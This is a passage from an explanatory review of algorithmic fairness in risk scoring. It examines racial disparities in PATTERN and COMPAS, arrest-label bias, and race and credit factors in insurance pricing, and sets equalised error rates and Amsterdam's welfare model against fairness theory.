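Hispanic and white men had nearly the same base rate, yet PATTERN's higher-risk label was wrong for 34% of the Hispanic men who received it and 28% of the white men. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with others, suggests that such differences might arise because tools developed mainly on white people work less well for minority groups with more varied backgrounds. PATTERN instead underestimated the risk of Native American men, and 53% of those with a lower-risk label reoffended.

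PATTERN's second score, for violent offences, underestimated the risk of Black men by 4.9 points relative to white men. The false-positive rate was 47% for Black men and 29% for white men. If the PPVs and false-negative rates had been equal, the difference in base rates (24.8% for Black men and 13.0% for white men) would have produced a gap of about 30 points instead of 18. Correcting the general score would move some Black men into the lower-risk group, but correcting the violence score would move some into the higher-risk group. A prisoner has to be in the lower-risk group on both scores to earn the extra credit.

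These faults have lasted for several years. Among men, the overestimate for Black prisoners grew again in the latest group, while the overestimate for Hispanic prisoners shrank slightly. The Attorney General's change to the thresholds in April 2022 reduced racial differences in the labels prisoners received, but it could not correct a score that means different things in different groups.

More recent evidence is scarce. The law requires a new validation every year, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page lists none for PATTERN after August 2024. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn tested PATTERN's predictive strength and racial neutrality in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (2025), but Labrecque and Hester were also the government's consultants, so this is not an independent check. In January 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress,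 published *Federal Prisons*, a review of the law behind PATTERN. It made six recommendations to the Bureau, several of them about collecting better data, and the Bureau accepted them all.

### When the outcome label is an arrest

Every figure so far is based on arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some people recorded as not reoffending must therefore have reoffended without being caught. If this happens equally often in every group, comparisons between groups may still be informative. If the police catch one group's offenders more often, a biased score can pass an audit.

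Suppose the police arrest 80% of reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B, and a risk score is perfectly calibrated for arrests in both groups. A score of 40% then means a 50% chance of reoffending in A and an 80% chance in B. The score overstates A's risk relative to B's, but any audit based on arrests would find that a given score means the same thing in both groups.

Unequal detection of reoffending could substantially change the COMPAS results. Suppose every arrest in ProPublica's original data reflected a real offence, and the police caught every Black reoffender but only 77% of white reoffenders. About 296 of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest would then have reoffended undetected, and the true base rate would be 51% in both groups. If the undetected reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the detected ones, the white false-positive rate would fall from 23% to 16%, while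 the Black rate would stay at 45%. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 77% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants would have reoffended. Under these assumptions, COMPAS would fail both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's, and differing base rates could not explain the failures.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) turns this kind of calculation into a general method. An auditor varies the assumed level of bias in the arrest data and observes when the conclusions about calibration, predictive parity or error rates change. This shows how much bias would overturn a finding, but the auditor cannot determine the actual level of bias from the arrest data.

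Comparing types of offence is one way to test whether uneven policing is the main source of the difference in base rates. Police find many drug offences by looking for them, whereas victims report many violent ones, so if policing were the main source, the difference should be smaller for violence. In the two audits it is larger. In Broward County, Black defendants were 1.3 times as likely as white defendants to have any new arrest and 1.5 times as likely to have one for a violent offence. Among men leaving federal prison, the ratios were 1.2 and 1.9.

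This suggests that uneven policing is not the whole explanation, but the test is rough. The federal definition of violence includes weapons offences, which the police often discover by searching people. Broward's definition excludes them, but Barenstein found that ProPublica made the same mistake with follow-up periods in its data on violence.

Arrests are also an incomplete record of violent crime. Arrests followed 58% of murders, 50% of assaults and 24% of rapes and robberies in the police records examined in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). Two people who are equally likely to commit another violent crime can therefore have different chances of arrest if one tends to commit robberies and the other assaults. Arrest rates also varied widely between places, so a score built on arrests will underestimate the risk of groups who live mainly where police make fewer arrests.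 The same distortion affects the record of past arrests that most scores use as an input.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tries to estimate the offences missing from arrest records, using data from Harris County, Texas. Risk scores showed only modest racial bias when the paper compared people with similar arrest histories, but people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of offences. The paper therefore used national surveys of crime victims and drug users to estimate how often each type of offence leads to arrest in each group, and divided the number of arrests by that rate. For example, 100 arrests imply 500 offences if one in five leads to arrest, and 1,000 if one in ten does. The surveys provide evidence from outside the police, but the method assumes that national rates apply to one county. It must also estimate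 how many of the missing offences were committed by people with no arrest record.

A biased label also weakens the case for collecting more information about each person. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows this with a simple model in which a person's neighbourhood has little effect on offending, but heavier policing in some neighbourhoods makes arrest more likely. Adding the neighbourhood to the score improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime. An auditor with only arrest data would see the score improve and could not detect that it had become worse at predicting crime.

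In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used methods designed to separate causes from correlations and concluded that ProPublica's data contain racial bias and that models such as COMPAS amplify it. They inferred that making a score fairer need not make it worse at predicting crime, because the apparent loss of accuracy is in predicting biased arrests.

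Their inference is sound, since a score can lose accuracy about arrests and gain accuracy about offences, but it is harder to show that this has happened. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes, so nobody can check directly whether an adjusted score predicts offending better. They also mistakenly describe ProPublica's records as the data used to train COMPAS. ProPublica collected those records to test scores that defendants had already received, and Northpointe has never published the data it used to build the score. ProPublica's records therefore cannot show how much of any bias entered when Northpointe built it.

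The federal prison system is considering using reconvictions instead of arrests as the label for PATTERN. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to obtain reconviction data, and the National Institute of Justice hopes the change might reduce some of PATTERN's racial differences. A conviction requires stronger evidence than an arrest, so the new label would exclude arrests that don't end in conviction, but it would still miss offences that the police never detected.

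## Insurance records on rating factors and bans

Insurers record what each customer paid and claimed, so researchers can use these records to check directly whether differences in price match differences in cost. They need premiums and claims for the same groups of people, but many well-known studies have only one of the two, or have claims only as neighbourhood averages.

### Race-based life insurance

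In the 1870s, US companies began selling small life policies to poor workers, including former slaves, and collecting a few cents a week at the door. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) recounts that the two largest sellers, Prudential and Metropolitan Life, at first charged Black and white customers the same. In March 1881, Prudential told its agents that Black adults would get one-third less cover for the same weekly premium, which made each dollar of cover 50% more expensive. It also raised the premium for Black children. Prudential cited "excessive mortality" as the reason. Metropolitan adopted the same one-third cut later that year.

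Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, defended such practices in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). He found that Black death rates were nearly twice white ones at most ages, and attributed the difference to inborn racial traits. The following year Kelly Miller, writing for the American Negro Academy, objected that the 1890 census behind Hoffman's figures had sampling problems and that Hoffman had not allowed enough for living conditions. Even an accurate census could not have shown whether the 1881 surcharge matched the insurance claims Prudential received, because the people who bought its policies were not a random sample of the population.

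Metropolitan later used a better design by studying its own policyholders. Between 1911 and 1916, the death rate among those aged 35 to 44 was 20% higher for Black men than for white men, and more than 72% higher for white men than for white women. Yet Metropolitan had separate "substandard" plans for Black customers and charged men and women the same. The racial difference was larger at younger ages, but the statistics alone cannot explain why the company priced by race and ignored sex.

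Massachusetts banned race-based premiums and benefits in 1884, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota had followed by 1895. The laws could not make companies seek Black customers, and most companies told their agents in those states not to. Prudential stopped seeking Black customers anywhere. Metropolitan returned to equal premiums in 1894, but only for Black applicants who passed a full medical examination. It brought back separate plans in 1907, and paid its agents no commission when they sold a Black customer a standard policy. Bouk concludes in *The Requirements of Risk* that insurers continued to argue that different risks required different treatment, and that this argument eventually undermined the laws.

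Metropolitan ended its substandard plans in 1948, and the industry adopted a single mortality table in the early 1960s, although the difference in death rates had not disappeared. In a 1939 report to state regulators, Black mortality among holders of these small policies was 83% above white mortality. Heen attributes the change to civil-rights pressure and to the rejection of biological theories of race after the Second World War. Falling death rates also helped, because companies could equalise prices while reducing them for everyone. Some old policies kept their original terms for decades. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders, some of whom had paid up to a third more than white customers until that year.

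### Credit scores and car insurance claims

Insurers no longer price by race, but since the 1990s many have predicted claims using credit-based insurance scores, which summarise a person's debts, missed payments and length of credit history. In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to find out whether the scores predict claims by acting as a proxy for race.

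The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used premiums, claims and scores from five insurers with 27% of the car insurance market, covering policies in force in 2000 and 2001. The FTC added data on race and ethnicity and divided drivers into ten equal groups by score. After adjusting for age, driving record and other standard factors, it found that insurers paid 1.7 times as much for damage to other people's property in the lowest-scoring tenth as in the highest. Low scorers made more claims, but their claims were not larger. Even the lowest tenth made only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, so most drivers who paid more because of a low score had no collision claim that year.

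The lowest tenth of scores included 26% of African Americans, and the highest tenth included 3%. On average, using the scores raised predicted claims by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered them by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites.

To measure how much of this came from the scores acting as a proxy, the FTC re-estimated their effect in a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The scores lost only a little of their predictive power. They would have lost all of it if low scorers had higher claims costs only because more of them were Black or Hispanic. The figures below show claims costs for the lowest-scoring tenth as a multiple of those for the highest-scoring tenth.

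| Type of cover | Race, ethnicity and income left out | Race, ethnicity and income included |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to own car | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft and other damage to own car | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The FTC found no proxy effect for damage to other people's property. The drop was largest for theft, where the FTC had no good measure of local risk, so race may have been a proxy for neighbourhood in that model.

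The FTC then predicted everyone's claims using the scores' effects from the second model but not those of race, ethnicity and income. This is close to the discrimination-free premium described earlier. The scores now raised predicted claims by 8.9% for African Americans and 3.5% for Hispanics, so the proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the original increase for African Americans and a sixth of that for Hispanics. Other rating factors, such as how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar proxy effects.

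This design separates the part of a price difference that arises because the score acts as a proxy for race from the part that arises because the score predicts claims within each racial group. It does not explain why the score predicts claims within a group. People with low scores may drive more miles, or may claim for small damage that a richer driver would pay for. The FTC tested whether they maintain their cars less well and found that this could explain little of the link between scores and claims, since the link was nearly as strong for new cars as for old ones. The FTC also tried to build a score that had smaller racial differences and predicted claims equally well, but was unable to do so.

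FTC commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the report. Consumer and civil-rights groups, in a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), called the report advocacy for insurers and argued that without a known connection to losses, insurers could just as well price by hair colour. This is an objection to charging people for something nobody can explain, but it does not show that the scores fail to predict claims. Hair colour would also have to predict claims to be useful to an insurer.

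### Premiums and claims by neighbourhood and ethnicity

Even if a rating factor predicts claims, the final premium combines dozens of factors and can still be too high for one group. Several studies have therefore examined the premium itself.

In 2015 the Consumer Federation of America found that predominantly African American neighbourhoods paid 70% more for car insurance than other areas. A trade association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk", a claim that cannot be tested by comparing premiums alone. ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports set out to test it with a study described in ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. The reporters compared premiums for the same safe driver across neighbourhoods in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, and set them against insurers' accident payouts there. *Minority Neighborhoods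 Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reports that some large insurers charged up to 30% more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. In Illinois, according to Atlanta Black Star, 33 of the 34 companies charged at least 10% more.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of premiums, but the cost figures are averages for whole neighbourhoods, so they are a poor guide to what a driver with a clean record will cost a particular insurer. Part of the gap may also come from how insurers draw their maps. ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* notes that many insurers charged one price throughout Chicago, which was higher than their price in suburbs with similar risk. Consumer Reports' *Auto Insurers Charging Higher Rates in Some Minority Neighborhoods* (2017) adds that households in mostly minority areas spent 11%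 of their income on car insurance, compared with 5% in mostly white areas. Those percentages measure hardship, and would differ even if every premium matched expected claims.

*Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, from the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, uses premiums and claims for individual policies. Insurers do not record race, so consultants inferred it from each customer's name and address. They could link premiums to claims paid for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The last column below is calculated from their figures, and all amounts are rounded.

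| Inferred group | Average premium | Average claims | Claims as share of premium | Premium minus claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% | $453 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% | $413 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% | $489 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% | $455 |

Black drivers paid 1.4 times as much as white drivers, but their claims cost 2.4 times as much. The FTC had found the same pattern in national data for 2000 and 2001, when insurers paid out 80% of African Americans' premiums in claims and 62% of white customers'. These ratios don't by themselves show that Black drivers were undercharged, because premiums also cover expenses, some of which are much the same for every policy. If each policy costs $200 to run, a correct premium is $500 for a driver with expected claims of $300 and $800 for one with $600, so claims make up 60% of the first premium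 and 75% of the second. Comparing dollar differences avoids this problem if expenses per policy are similar. Black drivers in Washington paid $314 more than white drivers and their claims cost $355 more, so the difference in premiums was close to the difference in claims. Hispanic drivers paid $149 more and their claims cost $114 more.

Errors in the inferred race make these comparisons less accurate. If two groups of equal size actually paid $1,000 and $700 on average, and the consultants put a random 10% of each in the wrong group, the averages would appear to be $970 and $730. The errors depend on where people live, so they are unlikely to be random and could also exaggerate a gap.

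Premiums can match risk on average for a group even if they are wrong for individual drivers. An insurer could overcharge Black drivers with clean records and undercharge those with poor ones, and the two errors would cancel out in the average. The Washington figures are therefore compatible with ProPublica's finding about safe drivers. The complaint about error rates also still applies. More than 80% of drivers in every group made no claim, and the Department found a racial gap in premiums among these drivers, though the gap was larger among those who did claim.

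The Department also estimated how much of the gap remained after adjusting for factors it considered legitimate. In the full set of policies, Black drivers paid $326 more than white drivers. Adjusting for age, driving record, type of cover and several other features reduced this to $271. The adjustment did not include expected claims, so the $271 does not measure overcharging. It may come from credit scores or homeowner discounts, on which the Department had no data. An industry representative told Congress in 2023 that credit scores are directly connected with hard braking and acceleration. The Department accepted hard braking as a reasonable basis for prices, but replied that the research did not examine how credit scores affect premiums by race.

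The City, University of London analysis of ethnicity and motor premiums, described earlier, can isolate proxy pricing. But its premiums come from a model, and British insurers' actual prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

### What bans do to prices

Researchers can use a ban on a rating factor to measure how much that factor contributes to a price gap, and whether insurers can recreate the gap from other information. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies such a ban using US home insurance policies linked to mortgages. In 2024, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more (24% of the average premium) than those in the highest fifth for similar cover and disaster risk.

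In June 2021, Washington State stopped insurers from using credit information. A court overturned the rule that October, and a second attempt at a ban failed in August 2022. Blonz and colleagues followed the same mortgages through these changes, which rules out factors such as the condition of the house. Compared with homeowners in the middle fifth of credit scores, those with the lowest scores paid about $175 a year less under the ban, and those with the highest paid about $100 more. The ban removed about 70% of the price gap between high and low scorers, and the gap returned once the ban ended. In California, Maryland and Massachusetts, which have banned credit-based pricing of home insurance for years, the gap is a little under half as large as elsewhere.

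Insurers evidently could not replace the credit score quickly with other factors. Part of the remaining gap may reflect factors insurers could still use, such as past claims, and some companies may not have fully adopted the new rule before the court intervened. Homeowners did not reduce their cover, but this is weak evidence against insurers' warnings about adverse selection because mortgage lenders usually require insurance.

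The study shows what caused the price difference, but not whether it matched a difference in claims, because Blonz and colleagues had claims data only by postal area, not by policy. Areas with lower average credit scores had more frequent but smaller claims, and higher total losses relative to the amount insured. This suggests that low scorers cost more to insure, but it doesn't establish that the difference is $550.

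US officials were still asking for better evidence in 2025. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on Personal Auto Insurance Markets and Technological Change* (2025) lists credit history, age, gender, marital status and education as "proxy factors". The trade magazine Rough Notes reports that the Office suggested that state regulators study their effect on costs. In the same month, Washington State's insurance commissioner requested *House Bill 1748* (2025), which proposed a study of whether credit scores and other factors have unequal effects on residents.

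The European Union's ban on pricing by sex, in force since 21 December 2012, differs from Washington's because it expressly allows insurers to use some factors correlated with sex. Denuit and colleagues explain that insurers may use a feature that truly affects claims, such as engine power or distance driven, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars over longer distances. They may not use a feature that is related to sex but has no effect on claims. A man and a woman with the same car and mileage must therefore pay the same, but men's and women's average premiums can still differ.

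Suppose, with invented figures, that men's claims average €600 and women's €450, and that mileage and engine power account for €90 of the difference. If insurers stop using sex to set premiums, a gap of at least €90 remains. Some of the other €60 also remains, because mileage and engine power now act as proxies for sex. If the gap settles at €110 and there are equal numbers of men and women, women pay €20 more than their claims on average and men pay €20 less. A study of premiums alone would show only that the gap had narrowed from €150 to €110. Researchers would need claims by sex to see that women were now paying more than their claims, and prices for men and women with the same car and mileage to see whether insurers had obeyed the ban.

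## Experiments that equalise error rates, and what they cost

An agency can equalise error rates by adjusting its decisions. Researchers have tried this on records of borrowers and defendants, and the city of Amsterdam tried a related adjustment on welfare applicants. The drawbacks varied widely, and only some of them follow from the proofs.

### Group thresholds and lotteries

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a method that changes who gets the high-risk label without changing the score.

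1. For each group, calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates at every possible threshold.
2. Add the pairs of rates that a lottery can reach. If a random half of a group faces one threshold and the other half faces another, the group's rates fall midway between those of the two thresholds.
3. Keep the pairs that every group can reach, and choose the one whose errors cost least.

For groups A and B, the method produces the lotteries already described, which remove the label from a third of A's people who score 0.7 and give it to one in six of B's people who score 0.2. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of 23.8% and a false-negative rate of 44.4%, but the PPV is 70% in A and 50% in B. The share of correct labels falls from 76% to 68%, or 161 more mistakes among 2,000 people.

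These labels are the best choice if the two kinds of error are equally bad. If a false positive is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false negative, the least harmful way to equalise the rates is to label nobody. If the rates did not have to be equal, labelling people with a 70% risk would still be worthwhile until a false positive was 2.3 times as bad as a false negative.

The method requires the agency to know each person's group and to treat people with the same score differently because of it, which may be unlawful. Researchers still often use it as a first step, as Penn and Patty do in their model.

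Hardt and colleagues tested ways to equalise error rates on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, counting failure to pay any debt for at least 90 days as a default. They assumed that a lender profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. The most profitable rule sets a separate threshold for each racial group, and a single threshold for everyone earns 99.3% as much. But under the single threshold, Black people who would not default are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian people who would not default.

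Equalising both error rates reduced profit to 80.2% of the maximum. A weaker rule, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, requires only that people who would not default have the same chance of a loan in every group. If a refusal counts as a high-risk label, this means equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 69.8% for demographic parity. Equalising both error rates reduces profit more than equal opportunity does because the lender can then predict no better for any group than for the group whose scores are least informative.

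Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender that loses money on poor predictions has a reason to improve them. The argument is weaker for a court, since its errors mostly harm defendants and crime victims.

Hardt and colleagues also show that the effect of equalising error rates depends on why they differ. A score may have unequal error rates because it uses something like the language spoken at home, which reveals a person's group but has no other connection with repayment. Equalising the rates then removes a kind of profiling. If the rates differ because the score uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups, the adjustment is closer to affirmative action. They construct one case of each kind with identical statistics for scores, groups and outcomes, so an auditor with only those data could not tell the cases apart.

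### The cost in public safety

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the downsides of equalising false-positive rates in Broward County. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data to build their own score for the risk of a new arrest for a violent crime, which ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

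The safest such rule detains the 30% with the highest scores, whatever their race. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the safest rule with equal false-positive rates uses a different threshold for each race. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing higher-risk ones. Detaining the same number of higher-risk people instead lowers the false-positive rate, because more of them would have committed crimes if released. The court can then prevent more crime by detaining a few more high-risk people before the rate returns to its old level.

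They estimated the cost of three requirements, compared with the single threshold:

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Equalising false-positive rates would mean detaining 42 lower-risk people for every 1,000 defendants and releasing 42 higher-risk people in their place. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not equalise false-negative rates. Adding that requirement could not make the rule safer, so 7% is a lower bound for full error-rate balance in these data.

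The estimate treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and counts only those that led to an arrest. It also holds the number of detainees fixed, so all the harm appears as crime. A court could instead detain more people, and some of the harm would then fall on them. The sample probably has the same follow-up error that Barenstein found in ProPublica's files.

### A variable that adds little accuracy

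Removing some of the gap in error rates may involve a much smaller trade-off. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied what neighbourhood information contributed to the COMPAS scores of 4,775 men in Broward County. The formula is secret, so Jabri used half of the sample to estimate how the scores varied with the racial make-up, poverty, education and employment of a man's neighbourhood, after allowing for his age and criminal record. She then subtracted the estimated neighbourhood contribution from the scores of the other half and labelled the same number of men higher-risk as before.

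| | Original score | Neighbourhood part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all men | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| False-positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False-positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False-negative rate, Black men | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False-negative rate, white men | 54.2% | 49.0% |

The gap in false-positive rates fell from 29 percentage points to 20, and the gap in false-negative rates fell from 26 to 19. Accuracy also fell, with about seven more men misclassified in the test half, but that difference could easily be chance.

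Removing the neighbourhood part made the error rates more equal but reduced predictive parity. With the base rates in Jabri's sample (41% for Black men and 30% for white men), the original score had PPVs of about 50% for Black men and 47% for white men. Without the neighbourhood part, they were 51% and 45%. Her method may also have removed more than neighbourhood data. For example, COMPAS asks about criminal friends, and if the answers vary by neighbourhood, the method would have removed some of their influence too.

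### Small tolerances

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (*The Possibility of Fairness*, 2023) object that real programmes rarely need exact equality. They suggest that a gap of two, five or even ten percentage points in false-positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. Using calculations and five real datasets, they found many possible labelling rules that keep the gaps between groups small for false-positive rates, false-negative rates and PPVs at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Such rules were often easier to find when a programme could select only a few people, for example when a lender had a limited number of loans.

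The example of groups A and B shows why selecting few people helps. Suppose a lottery gives the high-risk label to 24% of the people in A who score 0.7 and 44% of those in B. The PPV is then 70% in both groups and the false-negative rate is 80% in both. The false-positive rate is 8.75% in A and 3.75% in B, so none of the three measures differs by more than five points between the groups.

However, the label now misses four-fifths of the people who have the outcome. Using the five-point margin on the other two measures as well can reduce that share to about two-thirds. People without the outcome are still 2.3 times as likely to get the label in A as in B. A margin in percentage points is easy to meet when both rates are small, so one group can still face several times the risk of another.

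Bell and colleagues also consider equal overall accuracy in place of equal PPVs, and present this as another version of the impossibility theorem. Their formula for a group's accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − FNR)·p + (1 − FPR)·(1 − p),

where p is the base rate. If the two error rates are the same number, the base rate has no effect. In Berk and colleagues' invented parole data, both rates are 40% for each sex, so predictions are right for 60% of women and 60% of men despite their different base rates. Exact equality was therefore possible in this version all along, and finding approximate equality does not weaken the original theorem.

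### Fairness software on four datasets

Programmers can also use free software packages that adjust a model to meet a chosen criterion. Elzayn and Goldin tested methods from two of them, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360, on COMPAS data and on datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. Some of the methods change the weight of each past case before the model learns from it, some add a fairness requirement to the learning process, and others alter the finished predictions.

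Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which raised the total in Elzayn and Goldin's identity.

Elzayn and Goldin built a model with a penalty for differences between groups in the average score of people with the outcome. On some datasets this also narrowed the gap among people without the outcome, but on COMPAS data it reversed the direction of that gap.

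### Which costs the theorems force

When base rates differ, equal error rates make the PPVs differ, because a high-risk label then multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor in both groups. In the example, the odds of the outcome are 2.3 times as high in A as in B, so the odds that a high-risk label is right must be too. With ProPublica's original base rates, equal error rates would make the odds that a high-risk label is right 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

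Better prediction cannot change that ratio, but it can reduce the loss of accuracy and narrow the gap between the groups' PPVs. If everyone in the example scored 0.9 or 0.1, with the same base rates as before, equalising the error rates would lower accuracy by about five points instead of eight, from 90% to 85%. The PPVs would be 90% and 79% instead of 70% and 50%.

No theorem determines how much accuracy, profit or safety an agency must give up to equalise error rates. The loss can be zero, as in the earlier example of two groups of 50 people, where a calibrated score with a single threshold already had equal error rates. The 7% rise in violent crime and the 20% loss of profit therefore depend on the particular records and rules used, and another county or lender could see much larger or smaller effects.

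### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried to make a score fair before using it on real applicants. Caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve requests for bank records or home visits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city designed a model, Smart Check, to choose the applications instead, aiming to find more errors with fewer investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

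The city wanted the same share of each group to face a wrongful investigation. This differs from equal false-positive rates because the share is of the whole group, including people whose applications do need investigation. In the example of A and B, the equalised labels give both groups a false-positive rate of 23.8%, but false positives make up 12% of A and 17% of B.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

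| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the first two measures, the model was worse for non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

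The city then reweighted the 3,400 past investigations used to train the model. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data. When the city tested the new model on the earlier applications, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap in PPV between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

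The theorems rule out equality on all measures at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

In mid-2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications for about three months. Staff checked each flag before anyone began a full investigation. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The reweighting cannot easily explain the reversal for women. The city had not adjusted for sex, and men were still at a disadvantage when the city tested the reweighted model on earlier applications. Either the new applicants differed from the earlier ones or staff judged them differently. The city had admitted that deciding what deserved investigation was partly subjective.

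The pilot also failed in its main purpose, as investigations increased and were barely more likely than before to find a problem. This was probably partly because the threshold was set too low. More than half of the past cases used to build the model had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations but would not by itself have removed the new gaps between groups.

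The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project. The *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic.

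## Thought experiments and moral arguments about which criterion matters

Amsterdam had to decide which inequality between groups it most wanted to remove, and it could not settle that choice with data, however much it had. Philosophers and legal scholars have approached the question through invented cases in which everyone's true risk is known and readers can judge whether anyone has a fair complaint.

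### Same risk, same treatment

The case for calibration starts from what a judge should do with a score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare the cost of detaining someone with the benefit of preventing a crime. Detention is worthwhile when

risk ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime.

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detention, the judge should detain people with a risk of at least 50%. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 25%. The threshold is the same for everyone as long as the benefits and harms are the same for everyone.

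A miscalibrated score can lead a judge to apply different risk thresholds to different groups without knowing it. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) supposes that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and that a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A Black defendant with an 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. This has the same effect as using a calibrated score and openly setting a lower threshold for Black defendants. Long considers this unfair whatever the base rates are. Different thresholds could be justified if mistakes did more harm in one group, but he thinks pretrial detention may do more harm to Black defendants, which would call for a higher threshold for them.

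Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, defends a single risk threshold on the grounds that defendants with the same risk should be treated alike. A court has to decide before it knows who will reoffend, so it can only compare defendants' risks. Error rates, however, are calculated among people who turn out to have the same outcome. To equalize them, a court might have to label white defendants high-risk starting at a 15% risk of reoffending and Black defendants starting at 25%. Someone with a 20% risk would then be labeled high-risk if white and low-risk if Black.

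Calibration alone does not guarantee that people with the same risk get the same treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated. The bank can still use it to refuse reliable Black borrowers who live in high-risk neighbourhoods, a practice similar to redlining, which is illegal. The argument for a single threshold therefore also requires that the score use the relevant information available.

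### Equal risk for people who will not reoffend

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat them. In two of her examples, the right decision depends also on how bad each possible mistake would be. In the first, a mother finds a live bat in the house with her baby. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In the second, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill, which is enough to hold John liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime.

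Hellman then gives invented figures for two groups of 100 people each, the Greens and the Blues, which she applies to parole:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 66 | 38 |
| PPV | 75% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False-negative rate | 9% | 58% |

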